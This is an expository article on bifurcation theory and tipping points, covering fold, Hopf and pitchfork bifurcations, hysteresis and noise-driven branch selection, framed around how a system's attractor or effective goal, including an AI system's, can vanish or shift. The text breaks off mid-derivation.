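# Bifurcations and tipping points: how a system's attractor vanishes or shifts

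## Attractors, parameters and effective goals

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in where a system settles, caused by a small change in its conditions. For example, an upright plastic ruler pressed from above stays straight until the load slightly exceeds a certain threshold, then bows to one side. Bifurcation theory is the mathematics of such changes. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, traces its origins to work by Leonhard Euler in 1744 and its modern form to Henri Poincaré. Climate scientists and ecologists more often speak of tipping points, a looser term for abrupt changes that are often hard to undo.

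The mathematics applies to any system whose next state depends on its present one, including a neural network during training and an AI agent performing a task. This raises the question for AI safety of whether a small change in such a system could abruptly shift or eliminate the outcome it reliably brings about.

### A ball in a valley

A ball in a valley filled with honey creeps downhill without building up speed, moving faster where the slope is steeper. Its *state*, meaning everything about the present that matters for what comes next, is a single number, its position $x$. In air, the state would also include its velocity. The *rule of change* turns the present state into later ones. In continuous time it is a differential equation, $\dot x = f(x,p)$, where $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state changes. In discrete time it is a map, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t,p)$, which takes each state to the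 next. The *parameter* $p$ is a quantity that stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the state evolves. Here it sets the shape of the valley.

If the ground has height $V(x,p)$, the rule in honey is $\dot x = -dV/dx$. Take $V = x^4/4 - x^2/2 - px$, which describes two hollows with a crest between them, and which $p$ tilts to one side. The rule is then

$$\dot x = x - x^3 + p.$$

*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation with added noise to explain warning signs of tipping in the Earth system.

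An *equilibrium* is a state at which change stops, so that $f = 0$ (for a map, a *fixed point*, where $F(x) = x$). With no tilt, the three equilibria are the floors of the hollows at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and the crest at $x = 0$. A ball balanced on the crest would stay there, but the slightest push sends it away. Only the floors are *attractors*, which are sets of states that the system approaches from nearby states and then stays in. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in that attractor. The basin of the left-hand floor is everything to the left of the crest.

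The ball settles in the hollow because the honey slows it. MathWorld's *Attractor* points out that systems that conserve energy have no attractors. Without friction, the ball would swing back and forth for ever.

An attractor can also be larger than a single point. A system with two state variables can settle into a repeating cycle, and one with three or more can settle into chaotic motion, which never repeats but stays within a bounded region. *Dynamical Systems and Their Bifurcations* (Dercole and Rinaldi, 2011) gives the full list of attractor types. Mathematicians differ slightly on what counts as an attractor. Milnor's 1985 definition requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of being in the basin, and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same starting points.

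The landscape picture is limited because a system with many variables usually has no quantity that, like height, steadily falls as the state changes. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that ecosystems are systems of this kind, and that theorists instead use a substitute landscape, the quasi-potential, which they construct by adding noise to the model. Such systems still have attractors, basins and parameters, which the landscape only illustrates.

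### Linear stability

One calculation usually shows whether an equilibrium attracts nearby states. If the ball is displaced from an equilibrium $x^*$ by a small amount $u$, the rule of change is approximately linear, so $\dot u \approx \lambda u$ with $\lambda = f'(x^*)$, and the displacement follows $u(t) \approx u(0)e^{\lambda t}$. In the untilted valley, $\lambda = 1 - 3x^2$, evaluated at the equilibrium. On either floor $\lambda = -2$, and a small displacement halves about every 0.35 units of time. On the crest $\lambda = +1$, and the displacement doubles about every 0.7 units while it remains small.

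When a system has several state variables, the single slope becomes a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian, and its eigenvalues replace $\lambda$. Each eigenvalue is the growth rate of one pattern of displacement. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part sets how fast the displacement grows or shrinks, and its imaginary part sets how fast it rotates. The equilibrium is stable if every real part is negative and unstable if any is positive, so the boundary is where the largest real part is zero.

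In a map, by contrast, each step multiplies the displacement by an eigenvalue $\mu$. After $n$ steps the factor is $\mu^n$, which dies away only if $\mu$ has modulus (absolute size) below one. Let the ball move in jumps of size $\eta$, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(x_t - x_t^3)$. At either floor $\mu = 1 - 2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, each jump leaves 80% of the displacement. With $\eta = 1.2$, the multiplier is $-1.4$, so the ball lands on the other side of the floor, further out than before, and does so again at the next jump. The floor no longer attracts the ball, even though its position and the steepness of the ground are unchanged.

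The linear stability test is local. Crawford stresses that it gives no information about the size of the basin, so a system may return quickly after a tiny push but leave the basin after a moderate one. At the boundary between stability and instability, the linear approximation cannot determine whether the system is stable, and the outcome depends on the nonlinear terms it neglects.

### What a bifurcation is

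Raising $p$ from zero tilts the valley to the right and moves the left-hand floor and the crest toward each other. At $p = 0.3$ the floor is at about $-0.79$ and the crest at about $-0.34$, less than half their original distance apart, and the eigenvalue at the floor has weakened from $-2$ to about $-0.86$. At $p = 2\sqrt{3}/9 \approx 0.385$ the floor and crest meet at $x \approx -0.58$, where the eigenvalue is exactly zero. For any larger $p$ the left-hand hollow does not exist, and a ball that was resting in it rolls to the other one, near $x = 1.15$.

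A *bifurcation diagram* shows all of this by plotting the positions of the equilibria on the vertical axis against $p$ on the horizontal axis, with solid lines for stable equilibria and dashed lines for unstable ones. One solid line rises from the lower left until $p \approx 0.385$, where it meets a dashed line, the crest. The dashed line runs back up and to the left until $p \approx -0.385$, where it joins a second solid line that continues to the upper right. Between these two turning points, the system has three equilibria for each value of $p$, and outside them it has only one. As $p$ increases, a ball that starts in the left-hand hollow follows the lower solid line to its end and then jumps to the upper one.

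A *bifurcation* is a qualitative change in a system's attractors, or in other sets of states that the rule maps into themselves, as a parameter passes a critical value. Dercole and Rinaldi picture the space of possible parameter values as divided into regions, with bifurcations as the borders. Inside a region, changing the parameters only stretches or shifts the pattern of trajectories. A randomly chosen parameter value lies inside a region with probability one, so nearly all small changes have small effects. *Codimension-one* bifurcations are the borders that a system generally meets when only one parameter varies.

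If none of an equilibrium's eigenvalues is zero (for a map, $+1$), a small parameter change may move the equilibrium but cannot remove it. The equilibrium can still lose stability if eigenvalues cross the imaginary axis away from zero (for a map, the unit circle away from $+1$). Some bifurcations cannot be detected from the eigenvalues because they occur when larger structures collide far from any equilibrium.

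### The target set as an effective goal

Attractors and goals are closely related, and Alex Flint makes the connection explicit in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations toward a much smaller target set, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The definition applies to the whole physical system, without dividing it into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. A team of builders, together with their materials and site, is an optimizing system because if a wall is knocked down overnight, the builders put it back up the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because the target set is no smaller than the set of starting configurations,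 and a molecule placed outside the bottle does not return.

Flint's simplest case is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly stepping down the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$. The program can still reach the same answer if its current estimate is overwritten while it runs, because $\sqrt 2$ is linearly stable. With Flint's step size of 0.001, the multiplier at $\sqrt 2$ is 0.984, so each step removes 1.6% of a small error. The basin is smaller than Flint's description of it as every number the computer can represent. An estimate of $-1$ goes to $-\sqrt 2$, and one above about 22.4 overshoots further at every step and never settles.

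Flint remarks that the target set is very close to what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor. It can be called an *effective goal*, the set of states a system reliably ends in from many starting points and after disturbances. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, reaches nearly the same idea from the study of self-organization, but requires the attractor to be thermodynamically "far from equilibrium", so that it needs a supply of energy to sustain it. That seems to rule out the ball at rest. Flint includes the ball and treats the difference as one of degree. With a robot whose task is to get the ball to the valley floor, the ball would arrive even if someone built a barrier across the slope.

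The robot also adds a weakness, because flipping one sign in its code makes it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this *retargetability*, meaning that a microscopic change gives the system a different target but leaves it equally robust, which no comparably small change does to a plain ball.

The phrase "effective goal" leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by a goal. The ball has no representation of the valley floor. Flint's tree grows toward its full size without intending to, and the essay deliberately sets aside the question of intention. The definition also does not distinguish a system that reaches a state because it planned to from one that slides there. It can even assign a goal opposite to the real one. Someone who badly wants to win at chess but always plays a much stronger opponent reliably loses, so an observer who looked only at outcomes would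 conclude that the player's goal was to lose.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system can correct disturbances and return to an attractor without anticipating anything, and so without agency in the strong sense. A reviewer commenting beneath Flint's essay objects that Flint's standard counts even bacteria and runaway warming as optimizing, whereas an agent also learns, meaning it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. More radically, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) holds that any system with outputs can be seen as goal-directed, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

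These objections count against treating an attractor as a full account of goals, but they are much weaker against the narrower use. Once someone has chosen which variables to watch, which disturbances to apply and how long to wait, it is a matter of fact whether the system returns to the same set of states, and whether that set changes when a parameter passes some value. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated creatures, leaves open the separate question of whether the shape of a basin could provide a general measure of goal-directedness.

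### State in one description, parameter in another

There are two correct ways to describe flipping the sign in Flint's robot, depending on what counts as the state. If the state includes the robot's memory, the flip is a push that moves the system from one basin into another. If the state is only the position of the ball, the robot's code is a parameter, and the flip moves the attractor.

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) make this relation part of their framework. They study a small part of a large system and treat the influence of the rest on it as a parameter that varies with time, so the small system's parameter is a variable of the large one.

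Network weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes, change roles in the same way. During training, they are the state, and quantities such as the step size are parameters. When training stops, the weights become parameters, and the state is the network's activity together with whatever it acts on. A bifurcation can occur in the weights during training or in this later state, so it is ambiguous to say only that an AI system "bifurcated".

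### Three causes of tipping

A system can also leave its attractor without any bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish three causes, and it helps to keep the ball in mind:

- *Bifurcation-induced tipping*: the attractor disappears or loses its stability. The hollow flattens out under the ball.
- *Noise-induced tipping*: random fluctuations carry the state away while the attractor remains. Someone shakes the valley until the ball hops over the crest.
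- *Rate-induced tipping*: the attractor moves, and the system fails to keep up. The hollow slides sideways so fast that the crest passes under the ball.

They produced all three in one simple model of the Earth's temperature, which Fang and colleagues recomputed. When the term for incoming sunlight shrinks slowly, by 0.0004 of its starting value a year, the warm equilibrium merges with an unstable one and vanishes. When sunlight is constant, random fluctuations alone can push the temperature into the cold state. In the last case, two other parameters shift together so that the warm equilibrium moves but never merges with another. The temperature keeps up with it at a rate of 0.16 but not at 0.18, and the critical rate is near 0.175.

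How to restore a system's effective goal depends on why it was lost. If a fluctuation carried the system out of its basin, putting the state back is enough to restore the old behavior. After a bifurcation, someone has to change the parameter, because the old target no longer attracts anything.

Later work has added other kinds of tipping to the original three. *Shock-induced tipping* results from one large disturbance rather than many small ones, and *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) treats it as the limiting case of rate-induced tipping in which the change is instantaneous. In *phase-induced tipping*, the system is already oscillating, and whether the same push tips it depends on when in the cycle the push comes. In *Frequency-induced Tipping*, Gao, Poloni and colleagues (2026) add a case from a predator–prey model, where the effect of a periodic influence builds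 up through resonance until a population collapses. The original three are still the usual starting point, but they are idealizations, and Hastings and colleagues expect any real example to combine features of more than one mechanism.

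## How an equilibrium loses stability when one parameter changes

Bifurcation has the most complete theory of the three causes of tipping. Mathematicians have classified what normally happens near the point where an equilibrium of a continuous-time system loses stability when only one parameter varies. There are two cases, the saddle-node bifurcation and the Hopf bifurcation.

### Why there are only two ways

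Eigenvalues move continuously as the parameter changes, so a stable equilibrium can lose stability only when at least one of them reaches the imaginary axis, where the real part is zero. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, $a+bi$ and $a-bi$, which reach the axis together. So either one real eigenvalue reaches zero or one complex pair reaches $\pm i\omega$, barring a coincidence such as two real eigenvalues reaching zero at once.

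In a system with two state variables, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at an equilibrium solve $\lambda^2 - \sigma\lambda + \Delta = 0$, where $\sigma$ is the Jacobian's trace and $\Delta$ is its determinant. The equilibrium is stable if $\sigma < 0$ and $\Delta > 0$, which is one quarter of the $(\sigma,\Delta)$ plane. As the parameter changes, the system traces a curve in that plane. The curve can leave the stable quarter through the edge $\Delta = 0$, where one eigenvalue is zero, or through the edge $\sigma = 0$, where the eigenvalues are $\pm i\sqrt{\Delta}$. It could also leave through the corner $\sigma = \Delta = 0$, but almost any small change to the system would make the curve miss that point.

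Kuznetsov's *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory* defines the codimension of a bifurcation, for a system with any number of variables, as the number of independent equations that must hold for it to occur. Satisfying each equation takes one adjustable parameter. In a plane of two parameters, saddle-node and Hopf bifurcations therefore lie along curves, while the double-zero bifurcation, where two eigenvalues are zero, occurs only at isolated points. When many parameters change together, the system still follows a single path through parameter space, which generally crosses codimension-one boundaries and misses bifurcations of higher codimension.

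Mathematicians call a bifurcation *generic* if it is typical. Crawford explains this as robustness, meaning that the bifurcation still occurs after a slight change to the equations, perhaps at a slightly different parameter value. A system that moves in steps rather than continuously has an additional generic bifurcation, the flip, which occurs when an eigenvalue leaves the unit circle at $-1$.

### From many variables to one or two

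Near a saddle-node bifurcation, one variable is enough to describe how the behavior changes, even in a system with thousands of state variables. Near a Hopf bifurcation, two are enough. At the saddle-node, one eigenvalue is zero. If the equilibrium was stable until then, all the others still have negative real parts, so displacements in those directions decay exponentially. Nearby states quickly approach a curve and then move slowly along it. At a Hopf bifurcation, they approach a two-dimensional surface. This curve or surface is the *center manifold*, and *center-manifold reduction* means studying only the motion on it. Kuznetsov justifies this step with a 1975 theorem by Shoshitaishvili, which shows that near the bifurcation the full system has the same pattern of trajectories as the reduced one combined with simple exponential decay or growth in the remaining directions.

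It would be a mistake simply to delete the fast variables. Consider

$$\dot x = xy + x^3, \qquad \dot y = -y - 2x^2,$$

whose eigenvalues at the origin are $0$ and $-1$. Setting $y = 0$ leaves $\dot x = x^3$, which suggests that $x$ runs away. In fact $y$ soon settles close to $-2x^2$, and substituting that value gives $\dot x = -x^3$, so the origin attracts nearby states. The two speeds are far apart. A stray displacement of $y$ halves in about 0.7 units of time, whereas $x$, starting from 0.1, takes about 150.

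Changes of coordinates then strip the reduced equation down to a *normal form*, the simplest equation with the same behavior. For the saddle-node, write the rule of change as

$$f(x,p) = f_0(p) + f_1(p)\,x + f_2(p)\,x^2 + \dots$$

At the critical parameter value $f_0 = 0$, because the origin is an equilibrium, and $f_1 = 0$, because the eigenvalue is zero. For nearby parameter values, a small shift of the origin removes the linear term. The constant that remains becomes a new parameter $\beta$, and rescaling turns the coefficient of the square into plus or minus one:

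$$\dot y = \beta \pm y^2.$$

Kuznetsov proves that the cubic and higher terms make no qualitative difference close to the origin. According to *Saddle-node bifurcation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the derivation requires the coefficient $f_2$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to the parameter to both be nonzero at the critical point. The second condition means that the parameter directly affects how fast the state changes.

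With the plus sign, the system has a stable equilibrium at $-\sqrt{-\beta}$ and an unstable one at $+\sqrt{-\beta}$ while $\beta$ is negative. They meet at $\beta = 0$, and there are none for positive $\beta$. The gap between them is $2\sqrt{-\beta}$, so it closes faster as $\beta$ approaches zero. It is 0.4 wide at $\beta = -0.04$ and 0.2 wide at $\beta = -0.01$, so half the gap closes in the last quarter of the change from $\beta = -0.04$ to $\beta = 0$.

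### Bifurcations that need extra structure

Some systems have an equilibrium that exists for every value of the parameter. For example, a population that receives no immigrants has an equilibrium at zero whatever its growth rate. A simple model is $\dot x = px - x^2$, where $x$ is the population size and $p$ is the growth rate per animal when the population is small. The population dies out when $p$ is negative and settles at $x = p$ when $p$ is positive. The equilibria $x = 0$ and $x = p$ cross at $p = 0$ and exchange stability, which is called a *transcritical bifurcation*. An eigenvalue reaches zero there, but the bifurcation is not a saddle-node, because changing $p$ does not change $\dot x$ at $x = 0$.

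The exchange of stability depends on zero being an exact equilibrium. If immigration adds 0.01 to the right-hand side, the stable population rises smoothly as the growth rate $p$ increases, and there is no bifurcation. If hunters instead remove animals at a constant rate of 0.01, the population shrinks to 0.1 as $p$ falls to 0.2, then collapses through a saddle-node bifurcation. Crawford shows that, in general, a small arbitrary term either splits a transcritical bifurcation into two saddle-nodes or removes it. The pitchfork is similarly fragile because it depends on exact mirror symmetry.

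A textbook on Ximera, Ohio State University's platform for online courses, describes saddle-nodes as the most likely of the bifurcations in which an eigenvalue reaches zero, which is true for equations without constraints. In models of populations without immigration, however, the transcritical bifurcation is the usual case, and small changes to the birth and death rates do not remove it. Which bifurcation is generic therefore depends on which changes the system could actually undergo, and this cannot be determined from the mathematics.

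### The fold and hysteresis

The saddle-node is also called a *fold*, after the shape of its bifurcation diagram. The ball in the tilted valley goes through one. Writing $h$ for the tilt, its equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = h + x - x^3.$$

Suppose that the ball rests in the right-hand hollow at $h = 0$, and that $h$ then falls slowly enough for the ball to follow the bottom of the hollow as it moves.

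| Tilt $h$ | Floor of the right-hand hollow | Crest | Eigenvalue at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −2.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.946 | 0.101 | −1.68 |
| −0.2 | 0.879 | 0.209 | −1.32 |
| −0.3 | 0.786 | 0.339 | −0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.630 | 0.523 | −0.19 |
| −0.385 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.00 |

Before the last row of the table, the stable equilibrium only drifts. Differentiating the equilibrium condition $h + x - x^3 = 0$ shows that it moves at a rate of $1/|\lambda|$ per unit of $h$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue in the table. The rate is 0.5 at the start and more than 5 at $h = -0.38$. The drift adds up to 0.42, so a system can end up with a noticeably different effective goal without any bifurcation. Reversing the change in $h$ at this stage moves the equilibrium back along the same path.

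The right-hand hollow vanishes when its eigenvalue, $1 - 3x^2$, reaches zero, and the ball moves to the only remaining equilibrium, near $x = -1.155$. This jump is about four times as long as the ball's earlier drift. The eigenvalue at the new equilibrium is $-3$, so the ball recovers from small pushes faster than it did at the start.

When $h$ returns to zero, the ball settles at $-1$ because it is still in the left-hand hollow. It jumps back to the right only when $h$ rises above $+0.385$, and lowering $h$ to zero then returns it to 1. This is *hysteresis*: the jumps in the two directions happen at different values of $h$. Between the two folds, the ball's position depends on where it has been as well as on $h$. In this range, a strong enough push over the crest would also return the ball to the right-hand hollow without a change in $h$.

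A second parameter can remove the jump. In $\dot x = h + bx - x^3$, $b$ sets how deep the hollows are, and the folds lie where $27h^2 = 4b^3$. They are at $h = \pm 0.385$ when $b = 1$, but at only $h = \pm 0.048$ when $b = 0.25$. The two curves of folds meet in a sharp point, the *cusp*, at $b = h = 0$. For negative $b$ there is only one hollow, so no jump can occur. Someone who can control both parameters can therefore move the ball smoothly from one side to the other by making $b$ negative, changing the sign of $h$, and then restoring $b$. With the same starting and finishing conditions, the ball would jump if $b$ stayed fixed and $h$ passed a fold.

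Not every system has a second fold that makes the return possible. A harvested population that Kuznetsov sets as an exercise has only one fold. In rescaled units, with a harvest of $a$ per unit of time, the equation is $\dot x = x(1-x) - a$. As $a$ rises to 0.25, the stable equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.5, so a stock at half its natural size can be close to collapse. Above 0.25 there is no equilibrium, and the population declines to extinction. A small cut in the harvest can reverse the decline only if it comes early enough. Cutting the harvest to 0.24 restores equilibria at 0.6 and 0.4, but the lower one is unstable, and a population that has already fallen below 0.4 keeps falling.

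### The Hopf bifurcation: soft and hard loss

No eigenvalue is zero at a Hopf bifurcation, so the equilibrium still exists past the bifurcation. A system exactly at the equilibrium would stay there, but nearby states now spiral away from it.

On the two-dimensional center manifold, let $r$ be the distance from the equilibrium and $\theta$ the angle around it. In suitable coordinates, the leading terms are

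$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \mu r + l r^3, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega,$$

where $\mu \pm i\omega$ is the critical pair of eigenvalues. The parameter changes $\mu$ from negative to positive. The number $l$ is, up to a positive factor, the *first Lyapunov coefficient*, and it measures whether the nonlinear terms pull the state back or push it further out.

The equation is this short because coordinate changes can remove all the quadratic terms and all but one of the cubic terms. Removing the last one would require dividing by the sum of the two eigenvalues, $2\mu$, which is zero at the bifurcation. The quadratic terms still affect the result, because eliminating them alters the cubic ones. If a complex number $z$ records the position on the center manifold, and the rule of change at the critical parameter value is

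$$\dot z = i\omega z + \tfrac12 g_{20}z^2 + g_{11}z\bar z + \tfrac12 g_{02}\bar z^2 + \tfrac12 g_{21}z^2\bar z + \dots,$$

then Kuznetsov's formula for the coefficient is

$$l_1 = \frac{1}{2\omega^2}\,\mathrm{Re}\left(i\,g_{20}g_{11} + \omega\, g_{21}\right).$$

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Hopf bifurcation* gives a version for any number of variables. Both versions require the second and third derivatives of the rule of change at the bifurcation.

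If $l$ is negative, the loss of stability is soft. With $l = -1$, the equilibrium still attracts nearby states at $\mu = 0$, though more slowly than exponentially. Once $\mu$ is positive, the system settles into a stable oscillation around the old equilibrium with radius $\sqrt\mu$, which is 0.1 at $\mu = 0.01$ and 0.2 at $\mu = 0.04$. In this equation the average position over a cycle is exactly the old equilibrium, so an observer who recorded only averages would miss the change. Making $\mu$ negative again shrinks the oscillation back to the equilibrium, with no hysteresis.

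If $l$ is positive, the loss of stability is hard. With $l = 1$, an unstable cycle of radius $\sqrt{-\mu}$ exists *before* the bifurcation and forms the edge of the equilibrium's basin. At $\mu = -0.04$ the system recovers from any push smaller than 0.2, and at $\mu = -0.01$ only from pushes smaller than 0.1. At $\mu = 0$ the basin has vanished, and any disturbance, however small, drives the state out of the neighborhood because there is no stable cycle nearby to keep it there.

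The eigenvalues are $\mu \pm i\omega$ in both supercritical and subcritical Hopf bifurcations. Even perfect tracking of these eigenvalues could therefore predict only when the equilibrium will lose stability, not whether the system will then begin a small oscillation around it or move far away.

Kuznetsov works the calculation through for a model of predators and prey. The prey $x_1$ and predators $x_2$ follow

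$$\dot x_1 = r x_1(1-x_1) - \frac{c x_1x_2}{\alpha + x_1}, \qquad \dot x_2 = -d x_2 + \frac{c x_1x_2}{\alpha + x_1}.$$

Here $r$ is the prey's growth rate, $d$ is the predators' death rate, and $\alpha$ is the prey density at which predators feed at half their maximum rate. Steady coexistence loses stability when $\alpha$ falls to $(c-d)/(c+d)$, which is one third if $c = 2$ and $d = 1$. The first Lyapunov coefficient is negative for all permitted values of the other parameters, so the loss is always soft, and the two populations begin to rise and fall around their old levels. The threshold and the type of loss can be derived exactly because the equations are known exactly and are short enough to differentiate by hand.

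### Where the system goes after a hard loss

With positive $l$, the equation $dr/dt = \mu r + l r^3$ sends $r$ to infinity once $\mu$ is positive. Real systems do not do that, because other terms take over at larger distances. The simplest way to represent them is to add a term that pulls inward when $r$ is large:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \mu r + r^3 - r^5.$$

Apart from $r = 0$, the right-hand side is zero where $r^2 = \tfrac12\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1+4\mu}\right)$. When $\mu$ is below $-0.25$, no such radii exist and every state returns to the equilibrium. When $\mu$ is between $-0.25$ and 0, there are two cycles. The inner one is unstable and marks the edge of the equilibrium's basin, as before, and the outer one is a second attractor. At $\mu = -0.1$ their radii are 0.34 and 0.94, so a push of 0.3 dies away but a push of 0.4 starts a large permanent oscillation.

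If $\mu$ rises slowly and the system is not strongly disturbed, it stays at the equilibrium until $\mu = 0$, then jumps to the outer cycle, which already existed and by then has a radius of 1. Reducing $\mu$ to slightly below zero makes the equilibrium stable again, but the large oscillation continues until $\mu = -0.25$. There the two cycles meet at a radius of 0.71 and vanish in a fold, and the system returns to the equilibrium. This hysteresis resembles that of the ball in the valley, except that as $\mu$ rises, the old attractor loses its stability instead of disappearing.

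The size of the jump depends on the balance between the cubic and higher terms. Kuznetsov analyzes $dr/dt = \mu r + b r^3 - r^5$, with a second parameter $b$, and soft loss changes to hard loss as $b$ rises through zero. For positive $b$, the system jumps to a cycle of radius $\sqrt b$, and hysteresis occurs over a range of $\mu$ of width $b^2/4$. With $b = 0.01$, the jump is only 0.1 and the range is 0.000025, so an experimenter with coarse measurements could easily mistake it for a soft loss. Kuznetsov proves that still higher terms do not change this picture while $\mu$ and $b$ are close to zero. The large jump at $b = 1$ is specific to the example, and no theorem guarantees one as large in every system with a positive Lyapunov coefficient.

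### What the theorems leave open

All these results are local, meaning that they hold in some neighborhood of the equilibrium and the critical parameter value. Crawford notes that the size of this neighborhood is generally unknown. The results can therefore establish that a system will leave the equilibrium, but not where it will go. In the valley and in the equation with $-r^5$, we can see where it goes only because we have the whole equation. The theorems also describe the system at each fixed value of the parameter, and Kuznetsov cautions that even a soft loss of stability can look abrupt when the parameter moves steadily.

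The theorems also do not determine which case a given system is in. Counting conditions rules out coincidences, but it does not imply that folds are more common than Hopf bifurcations or that soft losses of stability are more common than hard ones. Telling these cases apart requires the eigenvalues and then the sign of a coefficient built from higher derivatives. If a system's equations are unknown, the only evidence is its behavior, and small disturbances reveal little about the nonlinear terms until the bifurcation is close.

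The list of two also leaves out bifurcations that cannot be detected from an equilibrium's eigenvalues. *Safe, explosive, and dangerous bifurcations in dissipative dynamical systems* gives a fuller list of the generic one-parameter bifurcations of attractors, including global bifurcations and bifurcations of chaotic attractors.

Andronov and Pontryagin showed in 1937 exactly which systems in the plane keep the same pattern of trajectories under every sufficiently small change, and typical planar systems do. Their parameter space can therefore usually be pictured as regions separated by borders. This picture is less reliable for systems with more variables. Smale proved in 1966 that some of these have no stable system anywhere near them, so arbitrarily small changes keep altering the pattern somewhere. In such a system, an equilibrium whose eigenvalues are all off the imaginary axis still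 survives small changes with its stability intact, but the pattern of motion farther away may not survive.

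## Symmetric systems and the choice between equivalent targets

A perfectly straight plastic ruler pressed from directly above can bow left or right, and nothing about the ruler or the load favors either side. It bows at a *pitchfork* bifurcation, which depends on this exact mirror symmetry. A symmetric system that passes through a pitchfork gains two equivalent targets at once and settles into only one of them.

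### The pitchfork

Let $x$ be the sideways bend of the ruler, and suppose that the rule of change treats left and right alike. Reversing the sign of $x$ then reverses the sign of its rate of change, so $f(-x,p) = -f(x,p)$. This condition excludes the constant term and every even power of $x$, and leaves

$$f(x,p) = f_1(p)\,x + f_3(p)\,x^3 + \dots$$

Without a constant term, $x = 0$ is an equilibrium at every parameter value, so it cannot vanish in a saddle-node. It can still lose stability when its eigenvalue, $f_1$, passes through zero. If $f_3$ is negative there, rescaling gives the normal form

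$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx - x^3.$$

For negative $r$ the only equilibrium is zero, and it is stable. For positive $r$ zero is unstable, and there are two new equilibria at $\pm\sqrt r$, each with eigenvalue $-2r$. At $r = 0.04$ they are at $\pm 0.2$. The loss of stability is soft, because the new equilibria start next to the old one. (If $f_3$ is positive, the pitchfork is subcritical and the loss is hard.)

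Symmetry places the two new equilibria equally far from zero and makes them equally stable, with basins of the same size, but it does not determine which one the system reaches. Berglund and Gentz note in *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* that the state may lose its symmetry even though the landscape keeps it.

Without noise, $x$ can never cross zero, so its initial sign decides the outcome. At $r = 1$, a displacement of one millionth grows to nearly full size in about 14 units of time. With noise, if $r$ rises slowly from a negative value, the effect of the initial state has time to fade. In *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, Berglund and Gentz show that the system then reaches each branch with a probability close to one half, whatever its initial state.

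### A small bias

Real rulers are slightly bent. Hanggi, Moss and McClintock (1986), in *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise*, note that in lasers, fluids and chemical reactions the choice of branch always takes place with both noise and some asymmetry present, though the asymmetry may be very small. The simplest asymmetry is a constant bias $h$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = h + rx - x^3.$$

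This is the equation of the tilted valley, with the depth of the hollows now called $r$. For positive $h$ the pitchfork no longer exists. The positive branch is continuous, and the negative one appears separately at the fold, where $27h^2 = 4r^3$, or

$$r = 3\left(\frac h2\right)^{2/3}.$$

With a bias of $h = 0.001$, the rival appears at $r \approx 0.019$:

| $r$ | Favored equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Rival equilibrium |
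|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.010 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.100 | none | none |
| 0.019 | 0.159 | −0.079 | −0.079 |
| 0.1 | 0.321 | −0.010 | −0.311 |
| 1 | 1.0005 | −0.001 | −0.9995 |

A system that follows its equilibrium as $r$ slowly rises stays on the favored branch and never passes through a bifurcation. When the rival branch appears, the system is already 0.24 away from it. The bias has this much effect because the restoring force is weak near the critical point. At $r = 0$ the equilibrium is at $h^{1/3}$, so a bias of 0.001 moves it by 0.1.

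The bias has much less effect on a system that starts at $r = 1$. The boundary between the two basins is then at $-0.001$, so a randomly placed state is almost equally likely to be in either. The two equilibria are also almost equally stable. An observer who saw only the final system would therefore have little reason to suspect that one outcome had been nearly certain.

Unlike a constant push, an asymmetry that leaves the original equilibrium in place splits a pitchfork into a saddle-node and a transcritical bifurcation. *NLS Bifurcations on the bowtie combinatorial graph and the dumbbell metric graph* (2017), a study of nonlinear waves on networks, describes this case.

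### Bias against noise during a slow passage

In 1983, Dilip Kondepudi and G. W. Nelson began to analyze how bias competes with noise, in work on the chemistry of life. Amino acids come in two mirror-image forms, and organisms use almost exclusively the "left-handed" one. In a model that the physicist F. C. Frank proposed in 1953, each form speeds up its own production and the two forms destroy each other. An equal mixture can then become unstable through a pitchfork bifurcation, after which one form takes over. Brandenburg's review *Homochirality* (2020) notes that Kondepudi and Nelson's analysis can also apply to other instabilities that break a symmetry.

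In simplified units, their equation is the biased pitchfork with random noise of strength $\sigma$ added, and with $r = \gamma t$, so that $r$ rises through zero at speed $\gamma$. The cubic term is negligible while $x$ is small, and the solution is then

$$x(t) = e^{\gamma t^2/2}\int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-\gamma s^2/2}\,\bigl(h + \sigma\,\xi(s)\bigr)\,ds,$$

where $\xi$ is white noise. The integral adds up every past push, and the factor $e^{-\gamma s^2/2}$ gives real weight only to those that arrive within about $1/\sqrt\gamma$ of the critical moment. The system has forgotten earlier pushes, and later ones are too small beside a displacement that is already growing.

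Over the whole passage, the bias contributes $h\sqrt{2\pi/\gamma}$ to the integral, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma(\pi/\gamma)^{1/4}$. The system takes the favored branch if the total is positive, which has probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,h}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\pi}{\gamma}\right)^{1/4}\right),$$

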